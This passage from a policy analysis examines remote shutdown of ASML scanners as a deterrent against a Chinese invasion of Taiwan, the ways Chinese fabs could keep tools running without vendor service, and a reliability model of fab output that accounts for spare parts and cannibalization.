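An invader has less reason to seize a fab that it can't run. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) went further and proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded. They aimed to make the island "positively costly to maintain" if China took it by force (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC*). Because China might not believe the threat, they suggested a mechanism that would act automatically once an invasion was confirmed. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) describes the purpose as reducing the risk of war.

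A remote shutdown is a milder version of the same threat. It would injure nobody, and if ASML could reverse it, the fab could resume production after a failed invasion. An invader would also find it hard to get around the shutdown by moving the scanners, since customers can't dismantle and reinstall one without ASML's help, according to the company's presentation.

A threat can deter China only if its leaders know about it, and they seem to. On May 15, 2024, six days before Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office condemned American talk of remotely paralyzing TSMC, according to Ni and Li (2024) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. But China might invade even if it expected to gain no working fabs, because it claims Taiwan as its territory.

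Gordon asked why anyone would bother to disable machines that would be hard to run for long without ASML. If China's planners already expect the scanners to fail within months, a remote shutdown would deprive China of only those months of use. Those months matter a great deal for an estimate of how many AI chips a captured fab could make, but probably much less for a decision to go to war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* similarly argues that the United States can keep China from inheriting TSMC without physically destroying the company's fabs.

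Disabling the fabs could also hurt Taiwan. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would deprive Taiwan's military of chips for its missiles and undermine the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan gets from other countries' dependence on its chips. It proposes a chip embargo on China instead. This objection applies less to a remote shutdown, especially a reversible one, because TSMC's older fabs could keep running without EUV scanners.

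A threat to disable the scanners if China invades Taiwan might not cover a slower takeover. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese pressure on the island cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing then offers to buy 51 percent of the company and to protect the island's air and sea traffic. The stake would cost $153 billion, down from $357 billion before the pressure. If TSMC and Taiwan's government accepted, ASML and the Dutch government would have to decide whether to disable machines that Beijing had gained control of through a purchase.

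### Trust, mistakes and stolen know-how

Publicizing the ability to disable EUV scanners strengthens the deterrent but reduces customers' trust in ASML, since they may not want to buy a machine that its maker can turn off. Luo Guozhao, who founded a Chinese technology company, told *Global Times* that remote shutdown isn't technically difficult, and that people in the industry know about it but keep quiet to protect their companies' image. The article warns that customers around the world would trust ASML less if it made such a threat. *Global Times* has an interest in encouraging that distrust, but the concern is reasonable. ASML is unlikely to lose many EUV sales soon, because nobody else sells EUV scanners, but over a longer period the distrust could give governments another reason to fund alternatives.

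Baazil and Koc say Taiwan has more than 100 EUV scanners. If each stopped scanner costs €2,000 a minute in lost production, mistakenly shutting down 100 of them for one day would cost about €290 million, even if they all restarted without trouble. Someone who gained control of the remote shutdown system could do the same damage on purpose.

Officials might also have to make the decision quickly and with poor information. In October 2024, China surrounded Taiwan with 153 aircraft and 17 warships in an exercise that lasted more than 12 hours, according to Baazil and Koc. In the first hours of such an operation, officials might not know whether it was an exercise or an invasion. A reversible stop would make a mistake less damaging, but it would also weaken the deterrent, because an invader could hope to get the scanners restarted through negotiation or coercion.

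As Gordon pointed out, a disabled scanner can still be taken apart and studied. But Gilli and colleagues explain that copying it would be hard because so much of the skill is unwritten. A country that expected to capture only disabled scanners would have more reason to acquire that skill beforehand, by recruiting engineers or stealing documents. Baazil and Koc describe a former ASML employee who started a company in China using ASML's secrets, and another who stole confidential data and later worked for Huawei. Export bans already give China a strong incentive to acquire the skill, so the threat of a shutdown probably adds little. Baazil and Koc also report plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers so that an invader couldn't put them to work.

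## What the fab can do for itself

A fab that loses its toolmakers has eight ways to replace part of what they did. It would start on most of them in the first week, but some take longer to help than others. The table lists them in roughly the order an operator would come to rely on them. The times are rough engineering estimates for a well-staffed fab.

| Substitute | Works best for | Time to arrange | Main cost |
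|---|---|---|---|
| Run down stocks | Wearing parts, long-lived materials | None, if bought beforehand | Money tied up in parts |
| Train its own staff | Routine maintenance on any tool | 3–12 months | Mistakes while they learn |
| Hire the toolmakers' local engineers | Any tool they already serviced | 2 weeks to 3 months | Higher pay |
| Cannibalize idle tools | Large groups of identical tools | Days to weeks | The donor tool's output |
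| Repair modules | Pumps, power supplies, circuit boards | 1–6 months for the first of a kind | More repeat failures |
| Buy third-party or smuggled parts | Etch and deposition parts, some scanner modules | 1–12 months | High prices, lower yield |
| Accept looser tolerances | Any tool that still runs | Days to weeks | Lower yield |
| Install domestic tools | Etching, deposition, polishing, cleaning | 6–18 months, or years for scanners | Slower tools, lower yield at first |

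Most of the evidence comes from China, whose chipmakers have been preparing for a cut-off since at least 2022. They own hundreds of immersion scanners but no EUV scanners.

### Stocks and staff

A fab needs no special skill to use stockpiled parts, but it has to buy them before the cutoff. Fabs rarely disclose how many spare parts they hold, so purchases of whole tools are the best public sign of stockpiling in China. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Chinese companies bought $38 billion worth of equipment from the five big toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that five Chinese companies under US restrictions were among every toolmaker's top customers from 2022 to 2024. Much of this equipment went into new production lines, but a fab with surplus tools can use every part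 in them as a spare.

An ASML engineer takes close to a year to qualify for unsupervised work on an EUV scanner, so hiring people who already have the skill is much faster than training them. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field service engineers for China locally, and that toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the toolmakers left, these people would still live near the fabs and could do the same work for higher pay. Rules that bind American citizens wouldn't apply to most of them.

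The number of people needed is modest. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees and had more than 6,000 machines in the field around 2021, which is at most 1.7 employees per machine. At that ratio, 350 scanners would need about 600 people, many of whom already work in China. The ratio is a rough guide, because EUV scanners take more work than immersion scanners and the staff and machine counts are from different years.

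Hired engineers would arrive without the toolmaker's diagnostic software, its records of faults on other customers' machines, or the specialists they used to call. ChinaTalk says ASML sends some engineers from the Netherlands and elsewhere for certain kinds of maintenance, and a Chinese fab would find those engineers' skills the hardest to hire.

Even so, hiring engineers could greatly extend a tool's life. The hypothetical tool described earlier lasts about six weeks if the fab can fix all but one in five failures, five and a half months if it can fix all but one in 20, and almost 14 months if it can fix all but one in 50. Good engineers might reduce the share of failures the fab can't fix from one in five to one in 20, but reducing it further mostly requires spare parts.

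### Parts from idle tools, repair shops and unofficial sellers

Cannibalizing another tool is the quickest way to get a missing part. This works best in a large group of identical tools, where one broken scanner might supply a stage to a second scanner and a laser power supply to a third. It helps little with parts that wear out, such as edge rings and laser chambers, because the donor's will be worn too. Removing a delicate module can also damage it, and the fab needs the right lifting frames and calibration software to install it in another machine.

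Repair extends the life of parts the fab already has. Electronics shops can replace aged capacitors and transistors on many power supplies, and pump specialists can replace bearings and seals. The first repair of each kind takes longest because the shop has to work out the circuit and build a way to test it. Some boards contain custom chips or locked firmware that the shop can't copy. Scanner optics and stages are even harder to repair because few companies outside ASML's suppliers can polish, coat or measure them accurately enough.

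Chinese fabs already buy scanner parts from unofficial sellers. *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes fabs, including SMIC's, that obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems this way. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

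These fabs were trying to make older scanners more accurate and productive, because export rules let ASML do basic maintenance but limit upgrades. An engineer who can install a better stage can probably also replace a broken one. But the fabs did this work while ASML was still maintaining the scanners, and the article doesn't say how many scanners they upgraded or how well the upgrades worked. The article is therefore evidence that a market in scanner parts exists, but not that it could supply a whole fleet.

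ChinaTalk describes a similar trade in copied parts. Someone leaks a design to an unauthorized company, which can then sell the part even when the original maker can't. This works best for liners, seals and other simple parts of etching and deposition tools. As with the edge rings discussed earlier, a copied part may fit but still lower yield.

Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that China could buy restricted scanner components separately through other countries. They consider this less urgent than sales of complete scanners, because building a scanner from components is much harder than buying one. That difficulty is a good reason to control complete scanners first, but it does little to prevent repairs, because a fab with a broken scanner needs to smuggle in only the part that failed.

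A Chinese substitute matters most for the scanner's laser. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser's lasers could replace the light sources that Cymer and Gigaphoton supply, but gives no example of an ASML scanner running on one in production. The substitute would have to match the original's wavelength, range of colors and pulse energy very closely, because the scanner's lens focuses only a narrow band of light. Supplying enough parts would also be a problem, since 343 scanners would use about 40 laser chambers a month if each chamber lasts eight and a half months, as in the earlier example.

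### Looser tolerances

A fab can also keep a worn tool in production and accept more bad chips. Engineers only have to loosen the limits at which they stop the tool or reject a wafer, and they can restore those limits when a part arrives. Yield falls most when the tool is used on layers that need multi-patterning.

ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion scanner in China, has a matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm, meaning that layers printed on two such scanners line up to within about 2.5 nm. If a layer is made with two exposures whose errors are independent, the error in the spacing between their lines is larger by a factor of the square root of two, or about 3.5 nm. A worn stage that raises each exposure's error to 3.5 nm would raise the spacing error to about 5 nm.

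Small losses at each layer also add up. If looser limits ruin an extra 2 percent of chips at each of 12 critical layers, only about 78 percent of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive. The fab then loses more than a fifth of its good output, even though it finishes as many wafers as before.

A commercial fab might close a line with such losses, but a state that wants AI chips may cover the losses. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips it makes work. SMIC is developing the process anyway. A fab could also return to an older process with larger features, which tolerates more error but makes slower chips that use more power.

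### How many immersion scanners China has

Most accounts put China's fleet at 343 to 350 immersion scanners. The figure of 343 comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to end all immersion scanner sales to China and restrict parts and service at advanced fabs. Banasiak (2026) explains in *Liczby nie kłamią* that the figure estimates how many scanners Chinese-owned companies have imported since 2012. CTS didn't confirm that all of them still run, and it left out scanners at foreign-owned fabs in China.

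About 270 of the 343 are NXT:1980i scanners, which can make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Another 22 are the newer NXT:2050i, and about 45 are older models. Banasiak lists the remaining six as NXT:2100i scanners, while WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) lists them as NXT:2000i. Banasiak is probably right, because Fudzilla, a technology news site, also reports 2050i and 2100i scanners on China's newest production lines.

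Other sources repeat the CTS figure or come close to it. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, brought it to many English-speaking readers. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, published in Lawfare, cites Shilov and describes the 343 as the machines China relies on for advanced chipmaking. That overstates the number in advanced production, since the total includes the older models and some of the others may make less advanced chips. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates 350 "in operation" without giving a source. This may be CTS's figure rounded up, so it adds little evidence about how many scanners work.

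CTS estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. WinFuture notes that ASML's published results can't confirm these numbers. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 for 2024, by applying China's 70 percent share of ASML's immersion scanner sales to the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide. Both estimates may rely on that 70 percent share, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

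If CTS is right, more than half the fleet arrived in those two years. Young scanners should need few replacement lenses for a long time, but their laser chambers wear out as quickly as those in older machines. Most of the fleet is also the same model, which makes cannibalization and copied parts more useful.

It is also very large compared with the number of scanners that China's AI chips require. Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI chip's calculations. If a wafer holds 80 such dies and 20 percent of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures, so 110 exposures per wafer is a reasonable assumption. Huawei's wafers would then need 11 million exposures a year.

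Fedasiuk and Torres put one scanner's theoretical limit at 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate, nine scanners could print all the AI logic dies China needs. China could therefore lose most of its fleet and still print enough, as long as the surviving scanners were in the right fabs and SMIC gave those dies priority. AI chips also need memory, which comes from other fabs with their own scanners. A single fab with 20 scanners could spare far fewer, so China's resilience as a country is a poor guide to how long one isolated fab would last.

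### Domestic tools for steps other than lithography

Chinese tools can already replace many foreign etching, deposition, polishing and measurement tools. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had made striking progress in replacing foreign tools (*Can China build its own ASML?*). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies' market share rose between 2019 and 2024 by eight percentage points in polishing tools and by six points each in deposition tools and in etching and cleaning tools. Hwatsing alone accounted for nearly all the gain in polishing.

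Market share is only indirect evidence of quality, because many of these tools may make older chips. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, but thinks they might process fewer wafers an hour. It also doubts that Chinese toolmakers could quickly build enough of them to replace all of Tokyo Electron's.

The slower the replacement tools are, the more of them a fab has to buy. If a domestic etcher handles 80 percent as many wafers as the foreign one, a fab that loses 20 etchers needs 25 replacements, along with the floor space, pumps and gas lines to run them. The fab then has to tune each new tool for every step it will do. A fab that began years before the cut-off could do this one step at a time, but a fab that began after a sudden cut-off would have to tune many tools at once, while the existing tools it used for comparison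 were wearing out.

### Domestic immersion scanners in late 2026

In July 2026, an unnamed source said that China had begun producing its own immersion scanners (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group makes them, and deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers were due before the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reports targets of about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Most of the scanners' components are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back production.

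Even if Aishengna meets both targets, its 25 scanners would equal only 7 percent of the 343 that CTS counted. The Japanese parts are also a weakness, because the MATCH Act would restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. If toolmakers withdrew broadly enough to stop ASML's service, the withdrawal could also delay the machines meant to replace ASML's.

Nobody outside the project knows how well the scanners work, because the manufacturer has published no figures for speed or overlay, according to Tom's Hardware. The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing a scanner from the startup Yuliangsheng, whose development team joined the new effort. Tom's Hardware compares that scanner to a model ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC might fit it into a 28 nm process by 2027, but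 chips below 10 nm would require a redesigned scanner and several more years. Chiu also wrote in late October that China's new scanners were not ready for production.

Forecasts of when Chinese scanners will be ready differ by up to a decade, partly because they refer to different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years and no viable EUV alternative within ten years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date by which China will have a viable domestic scanner for 7 nm chips.

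AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts from how long ASML took to develop its machines. ASML is a natural comparison because it has 98.7 percent of the immersion lithography market. Chinese engineers could be faster than ASML because they can study its finished machines, or slower because they lack some of the specialized suppliers it worked with.

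A domestic scanner would still need photoresist. James reports that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion photoresist, so a physically isolated fab could run short of it even with plenty of scanners.

### Whether a service ban would stop the scanners

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026 that China's scanners would keep running without his company. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), he said that someone else would take over the service under another name as soon as ASML left, and that ASML would mainly lose its control over the machines and its knowledge of their condition. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, and that their former customers' fabs still run normally.

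Fouquet knows better than almost anyone what a scanner needs, but also has a strong interest in preventing a ban. ASML's sales in China reached €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36 percent of its revenue, according to Fudzilla. The share fell to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026, which is still a large business.

The comparison with other toolmakers is also weaker than it sounds. Fouquet didn't name any fabs. The American companies that left advanced Chinese fabs mostly make etching, deposition and inspection tools, and Chinese companies make substitutes for many of those. The fabs also kept getting support from ASML and Tokyo Electron. No other company supplies a full range of parts for ASML's scanners.

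Like Fouquet, ChinaTalk expects local engineers to keep working on the scanners. But it disagrees with him about parts, calling their replenishment the greatest difficulty, and says that losing the scanners could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. It draws on conversations with people in government and the semiconductor industry, but gives no count of parts in stock and acknowledges that nobody knows how the shortage would develop.

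Fedasiuk and Torres, who want Washington to press for a ban, say the fleet could run indefinitely if ASML keeps servicing it. Their main evidence on maintenance is the six-month interval discussed earlier, which comes from one unnamed expert. They don't estimate how far local engineers or unofficial parts could make up for the loss of ASML's service, so they may overstate how quickly a ban would take effect.

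The evidence on each substitute fits ChinaTalk's view best. Fabs could hire engineers within weeks, and independent specialists already modify ASML scanners in China. A steady supply of good laser chambers, sensors and optics would be much harder to arrange. If local suppliers could make only ten of the 40 laser chambers the fleet might use each month, about a quarter of the scanners could keep running at full rate once stocks ran out. That would still be about 85 machines, far more than the nine in the AI chip example.

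### Whether a ban would speed up China's own scanners

@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who reports having worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks a ban would give China what it most needs to build its own scanners. Aishengna could take over service of the fleet, which @lithos_graphein values at more than $25 billion, and take the machines apart to copy them. It would also gain access to scanner data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs can't see.

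This argument is partly plausible. A new scanner maker could learn from service data which parts fail, how errors grow with age, and which corrections work. A fab also has less reason to let an ASML rival dismantle a scanner while ASML will still repair it. But the scanners are already in China, and independent engineers already open them to replace stages and optics. Aishengna would also have to decode the data, and it wouldn't learn how to make a lens from a record of how one behaves. @lithos_graphein relies mainly on professional experience and gives no example of a toolmaker that caught up by taking over a competitor's service business. Because the writer is pseudonymous, readers can't check for financial ties to ASML or its competitors.

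Fouquet and @lithos_graphein also argue that access to ASML's machines weakens the incentive to replace them. Fouquet says customers who can't get a technology at all will work harder to develop their own. @lithos_graphein argues that it is hard for a newcomer to win customers, citing Nikon, whose immersion scanners are supposedly as good as ASML's but can't get into advanced fabs. In China, though, the government can pay chipmakers to use domestic scanners. Aishengna started production and found its first customers before any ban, so the incentive is already strong.

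Chiu argues the opposite, that continued service by American and allied companies speeds up China's own scanner program, and that Washington can respond with existing export rules. Service could speed up the program by making domestic scanners easier to test. SMIC can judge a domestic scanner only by running wafers through the rest of a working fab. If ASML's scanners are working well, it can print one layer on the new machine and the rest on proven ones, then trace any extra defects to the new machine. If the other tools were also failing, the results would be much harder to interpret. Service also helps the fabs earn money and gain experience, both of which they can put into domestic tools.

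Chiu's and @lithos_graphein's arguments could both be right, because a ban could make domestic scanners harder to test and ASML's scanners easier to copy. There is no public data on which effect would be larger. The net effect probably also depends on what the ban covers, since a ban that cut off Japanese components would hurt Aishengna directly.

Neither effect would change output much at first. Aishengna plans only 25 scanners by the end of 2027, and anything it learned from ASML's machines would take years to reach a production line. An estimate of a Chinese fab's output in the first year after a ban can therefore leave out new domestic scanners. It needs to account for how many spare parts are in stock, how many identical scanners are nearby, and how many laser chambers Chinese companies can make each month.

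## Calculating output from tool losses

An operator can estimate how many chips a fab can still make from how long each part lasts and which parts the fab can replace. The calculation can be done in a spreadsheet. It uses part failures to estimate the number of working tools, then the number of wafers those tools can finish, and then the number of working chips on those wafers. The result depends heavily on a few assumptions, especially about how well the fab can move parts from broken tools to working ones.

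The table defines the symbols and gives values for a worked example. The values are fictional and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Tools in the group at the cut-off | 20 EUV scanners |
| K | Working tools the fab needs for full output | 16 |
| m | Types of critical part in each tool | 10 |
| r | Failures of one part type per tool per month | 1/24 |
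| S | Spares of each part type | 6 |
| t | Months since the cut-off | Varies |
| T | Month in which the spares run out | 7.2 |
| n | Tools still working in month t | Varies |
| A | Area of one chip | 8 cm² or 1 cm² |
| D | Defect density | 0.1 or 0.2 per cm² |
| Y | Yield | Varies |

A part is critical if its failure stops the tool. Each scanner has one part of each type. r includes only the failures that need a replacement part, since the fab can fix the others itself.

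### How long the spares last

Each type of part fails once in 24 months on any one scanner. With 20 scanners, the fab needs a replacement every 1.2 months. In symbols, the group uses N × r parts of each type per month, so the spares last

T = S / (N × r) = 6 / (20 × 1/24) = 7.2 months

Six spares, each good for two years, can run out sooner than expected because of the division by N. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) applies the same division to particle accelerators. The average time between failures in a system of identical components is the average for a single component divided by the number of components. If a new part takes about as long to buy as the system's average time between failures, the facility needs more than one spare.

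### Tool losses with and without cannibalization

Once the spares are gone, the next failure of any critical part leaves a scanner dead. If the fab doesn't cannibalize, each working scanner has m parts that can kill it, each failing at rate r. The fleet therefore loses m × r × n scanners per month, which gives an exponential decline:

n = N × exp(−m × r × (t − T))

In the example, m × r is 10/24, or 0.42 per month, and the fleet shrinks by about a third every month.

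Cannibalization changes this because a dead scanner is mostly good parts. Suppose the first scanner to die needs a sensor. It still contains good parts of the nine other types. When a second scanner needs a power supply, technicians take one from the dead scanner, and the second goes back to work. The dead scanner can save up to nine others this way, one for each type of part it has left. If failures fall evenly on the ten types, the fab loses one scanner for every ten failures instead of one for every failure. The working scanners have m × r × n failures per month, so dividing by m gives a loss of r × n scanners per month:

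n = N × exp(−r × (t − T))

The number of part types has dropped out. The fleet now shrinks by about 4 percent a month.

Military logisticians worked out this kind of model decades ago. Simon (1972), in *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization*, extended an earlier model by Hirsch, Meisner and Boll to cases where technicians can move only some parts. The US Air Force assumed perfect cannibalization when it calculated wartime spares but no cannibalization for regular operating stocks, according to Gaver, Isaacson and Abell (1993), in *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items*.

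Real parts fail at different rates. An EUV scanner's droplet generator needs replacing within months, while its mirrors can last for decades. Without cannibalization, the fleet loses scanners at the combined failure rate of all the parts that have run out. With perfect cannibalization, only the scarcest part limits the fleet, because dead scanners supply plenty of everything else. If one of the ten types in the example failed every six months instead of every 24, its six spares would last only 1.8 months, and even with perfect cannibalization the fleet would drop to 16 scanners after 3.1 months.

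Swapping parts between broken machines can greatly shorten the list of spares that must be bought. Rose (1984), in *Test of the Dyna-METRIC Aircraft Readiness and Sustainability Assessment Model*, simulated a fleet of Army attack helicopters over the first 120 days of a hypothetical war in Europe. To keep to its flying schedule without swapping parts between grounded aircraft, the Army would have had to buy extra spares of 160 types, for $43 million. With unlimited swapping, it needed only six types, for less than $20 million, and one of these, an electronic amplifier, accounted for 99 percent of that cost. A fab with limited time to stock up should therefore first find out which parts would still be scarce after it had taken the usable ones from its broken tools.

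### From working tools to the fab's output

Because every wafer needs every step, the bottleneck sets the output of the whole fab. To find it, the operator divides the number of working tools in each group by the number needed for full output. The fab's output, as a share of full output, is the smallest of these ratios:

Output = the smallest n / K among all tool groups, up to a maximum of 1

A common error is to average over all the tools instead. Suppose a fab has 400 tools, including 20 EUV scanners, and needs 16 of those scanners for full output. If ten scanners fail and everything else keeps working, 97.5 percent of the tools still work, but output falls to 62.5 percent because the fab has only ten of the 16 scanners it needs.

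The bottleneck can also shift between tool groups. A fab that moves EUV layers to immersion scanners needs fewer EUV scanners, but multi-patterning raises K for immersion scanners, etchers and deposition tools. An operator therefore has to repeat the comparison for each tool group in each month, using K for the current process.

Finding the bottleneck in a running fab takes care. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) argues that ranking tools by how busy they are captures only one aspect of a bottleneck. Its index also includes queues, variation in processing, rework, and each group's effect on the total time a wafer takes. The simple ratio is usually good enough for a forecast over many months, because a group that has lost half its tools will stand out on any measure.

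Good scheduling can recover some output by keeping the bottleneck supplied with wafers. In simulations based on a real fab's data, Yeganeh and colleagues found that processing the quickest job first gave about 14 percent more throughput than processing wafers in order of arrival, and their best AI agent trained on past data gave 18 percent more. A fab that already schedules well would gain less, and no schedule can get more wafers through a scanner that is already running constantly.

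### The worked example

The fab has four more scanners than it needs, so output stays at 100 percent until the fifth one dies. The formula for n gives the month in which the fleet shrinks to 16:

- With perfect cannibalization, 7.2 + 24 × ln(20/16) = 12.6 months.
- Without cannibalization, 7.2 + 2.4 × ln(20/16) = 7.7 months.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, 24 is 1/r, and 2.4 is 1/(m × r). The fab needs eight scanners to run at half output, so replacing 16 with 8 gives about 29 months with cannibalization and 9.4 months without it.

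The two cases look identical for the first seven months, so early output is very little help in telling which path a fab is on. By the end of the first year, the fab that cannibalizes still has just over 16 scanners, while the other has fewer than three.

The next table changes one input at a time. All figures are months after the cut-off.

| Change | Full output ends, with cannibalization | Full output ends, without | Half output, with cannibalization | Half output, without |
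|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.7 | 29.2 | 9.4 |
| No spares | 5.4 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 spares of each type | 19.8 | 14.9 | 36.4 | 16.6 |
| Each part fails once in 48 months | 25.1 | 15.5 | 58.4 | 18.8 |
| Fab needs only 12 scanners | 19.5 | 8.4 | 36.1 | 10.1 |
| Fab needs all 20 scanners | 7.2 | 7.2 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 types of critical part | 12.6 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 8.3 |

The failure rate matters most. Halving it doubles every figure, because the spares last twice as long and the fleet then shrinks half as fast. Doubling the spares adds 7.2 months to every figure but does not slow the later decline.

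Spare capacity helps more if the fab can cannibalize dead scanners for parts. Doubling it from four scanners to eight adds almost seven months of full output with cannibalization, but less than one month without it. Cannibalization has an even larger effect on when output falls to half, delaying it from month 9 to month 29. Any estimate of these dates should therefore state how far the fab can cannibalize its tools, since this is one of the most important inputs.

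The example also counts failures for all 20 scanners, although 16 could do the work. The fab has 26 parts of each type, counting those in the scanners. If parts fail only while a scanner is printing, the fab uses 16/24 of one per month. It can lose ten of each type and still have enough for 16 scanners, so its parts last 15 months instead of 12.6. Rose found a related flaw in Dyna-METRIC, the computer model used for the helicopters. The model kept counting part failures for flights that shortages had already prevented, so its forecasts fell too steeply once the fleet missed its schedule.

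### Wear-out

A constant failure rate means that an old part is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. This assumption is reasonable for many electronic parts but wrong for parts that wear out. If every part in the example lasted exactly 24 months, and all were new at the cut-off, the fab would keep full output for two years. Then all the original parts would fail at once, and the six spares of each type would keep six scanners running for another two years.

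Most fabs have parts of mixed ages. If the ages are evenly spread, the parts still fail at 20/24 per month at first, and the spares run out after 7.2 months, as before. With perfect cannibalization, the fab then loses a scanner every 1.2 months. Full output ends at month 12.0, output falls to half at month 21.6, and the last scanner stops after about 31 months. Wear-out therefore barely changes when full output ends, but it removes the long tail of the exponential curve. Total output after the cut-off is equal to about 37 months of full production with a constant failure rate, and about 22 months with wear-out.

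Engineers often describe wear-out with a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise with age. *Reliability Considerations* uses it to estimate how fast a facility consumes spares, and notes that the calculation must also include failures of the replacements. Applying this to a fab requires each part's age as well as the average lifetime. Two fabs with the same tools and spares could lose output a year apart if one had just finished a major overhaul.

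### Random clustering

The formulas also assume that parts fail at regular intervals. In reality, one type of part might fail three times in a month and another not at all for half a year. In the example, random variation alone gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one type will have run out and stopped a scanner by month 4.2, although the average stock lasts until month 7.2.

Clustering reduces output even with perfect cannibalization, because the number of working scanners can't exceed the number of good parts of the scarcest type. With ten types, at least one is likely to have more failures than expected. When failures are random, full output in the example typically ends after about eight months instead of 12.6, and output falls to half after about 20 months instead of 29. Without cannibalization, full output ends after about six months instead of 7.7, but the date of half output hardly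 changes. The smooth formulas therefore predict the first loss of output too late, and a careful estimate requires simulating the failures many times and reporting a range.

Even a simulation may understate the spread. Models of spare parts usually assume that failures are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that happen at a steady average rate. *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) notes that real demand for spares often fits this distribution poorly. Failures in a fab can share a cause, such as a power cut, contaminated gas or a bad batch of parts. A cut-off makes shared causes more likely, because every tool may depend on the same inexperienced technicians and substitute parts.

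### Imperfect salvage

Perfect cannibalization requires every part to come out of the dead tool undamaged and work in the next one. Technicians have cannibalized military aircraft for decades, but not perfectly. Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues (2002), in *A Model to Study*, report that about 25 percent of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize. They also mention damage to parts during removal and extra work for maintenance crews. An EUV scanner is likely to be harder to cannibalize, since many of its modules need ASML's tools and calibration software.

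Output falls sooner when the fab can't move some types of parts between scanners than when it sometimes breaks parts while removing them. If technicians broke one in five of the parts they removed, the fleet in the example would shrink at about 1.2 × r, and full output would last 11.6 months instead of 12.6. If they could never move three of the ten types, every failure of a part of those types would put a scanner out of service once the spares were gone. The fleet would then shrink at 3 × r, full output would last 9.0 months, and output would fall to half after 14.5 months instead of 29.

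Rose's simulations show the same pattern. With unlimited swapping, the helicopters could keep to their flying schedule until day 70 or 72, depending on the computer model. Without swapping, they fell short from day 39 or 40. When Rose allowed swapping for 104 of the 334 types of part, they lasted until day 42 or 45, so swapping almost a third of the types recovered at most a sixth of the difference. These are model results for a 1980s helicopter, and Rose suggested that choosing the swappable parts by failure rate might have worked better. Still, they are a good reason to place a real fab closer to the case without cannibalization until someone shows that its technicians can swap the critical modules.

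Swapping parts also takes time. The sixteen scanners in the example have almost seven failures a month between them. If taking a part from another scanner and recalibrating it adds four days to each repair, the fab loses about 27 scanner-days a month, nearly one scanner's entire output. For simplicity, Hoover and colleagues' model and the formulas here both leave out this delay.

### Queues before the output falls

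Spare capacity makes up for failed tools and also absorbs the normal variation in a fab, where wafers arrive in bunches and tools stop without warning. As spare capacity shrinks, queues start growing well before output falls.

If there is enough work for 16 scanners, each scanner is busy 80 percent of the time it is available when 20 are working, and 94 percent when 17 are. Under a standard queueing approximation for identical machines with random arrivals, the average wait is nearly four times as long with 18 scanners as with 20, and about ten times as long with 17. With exactly 16, the scanners have no free time to catch up, so any delay is permanent. In practice, full output would therefore end somewhat before the fleet shrinks to 16.

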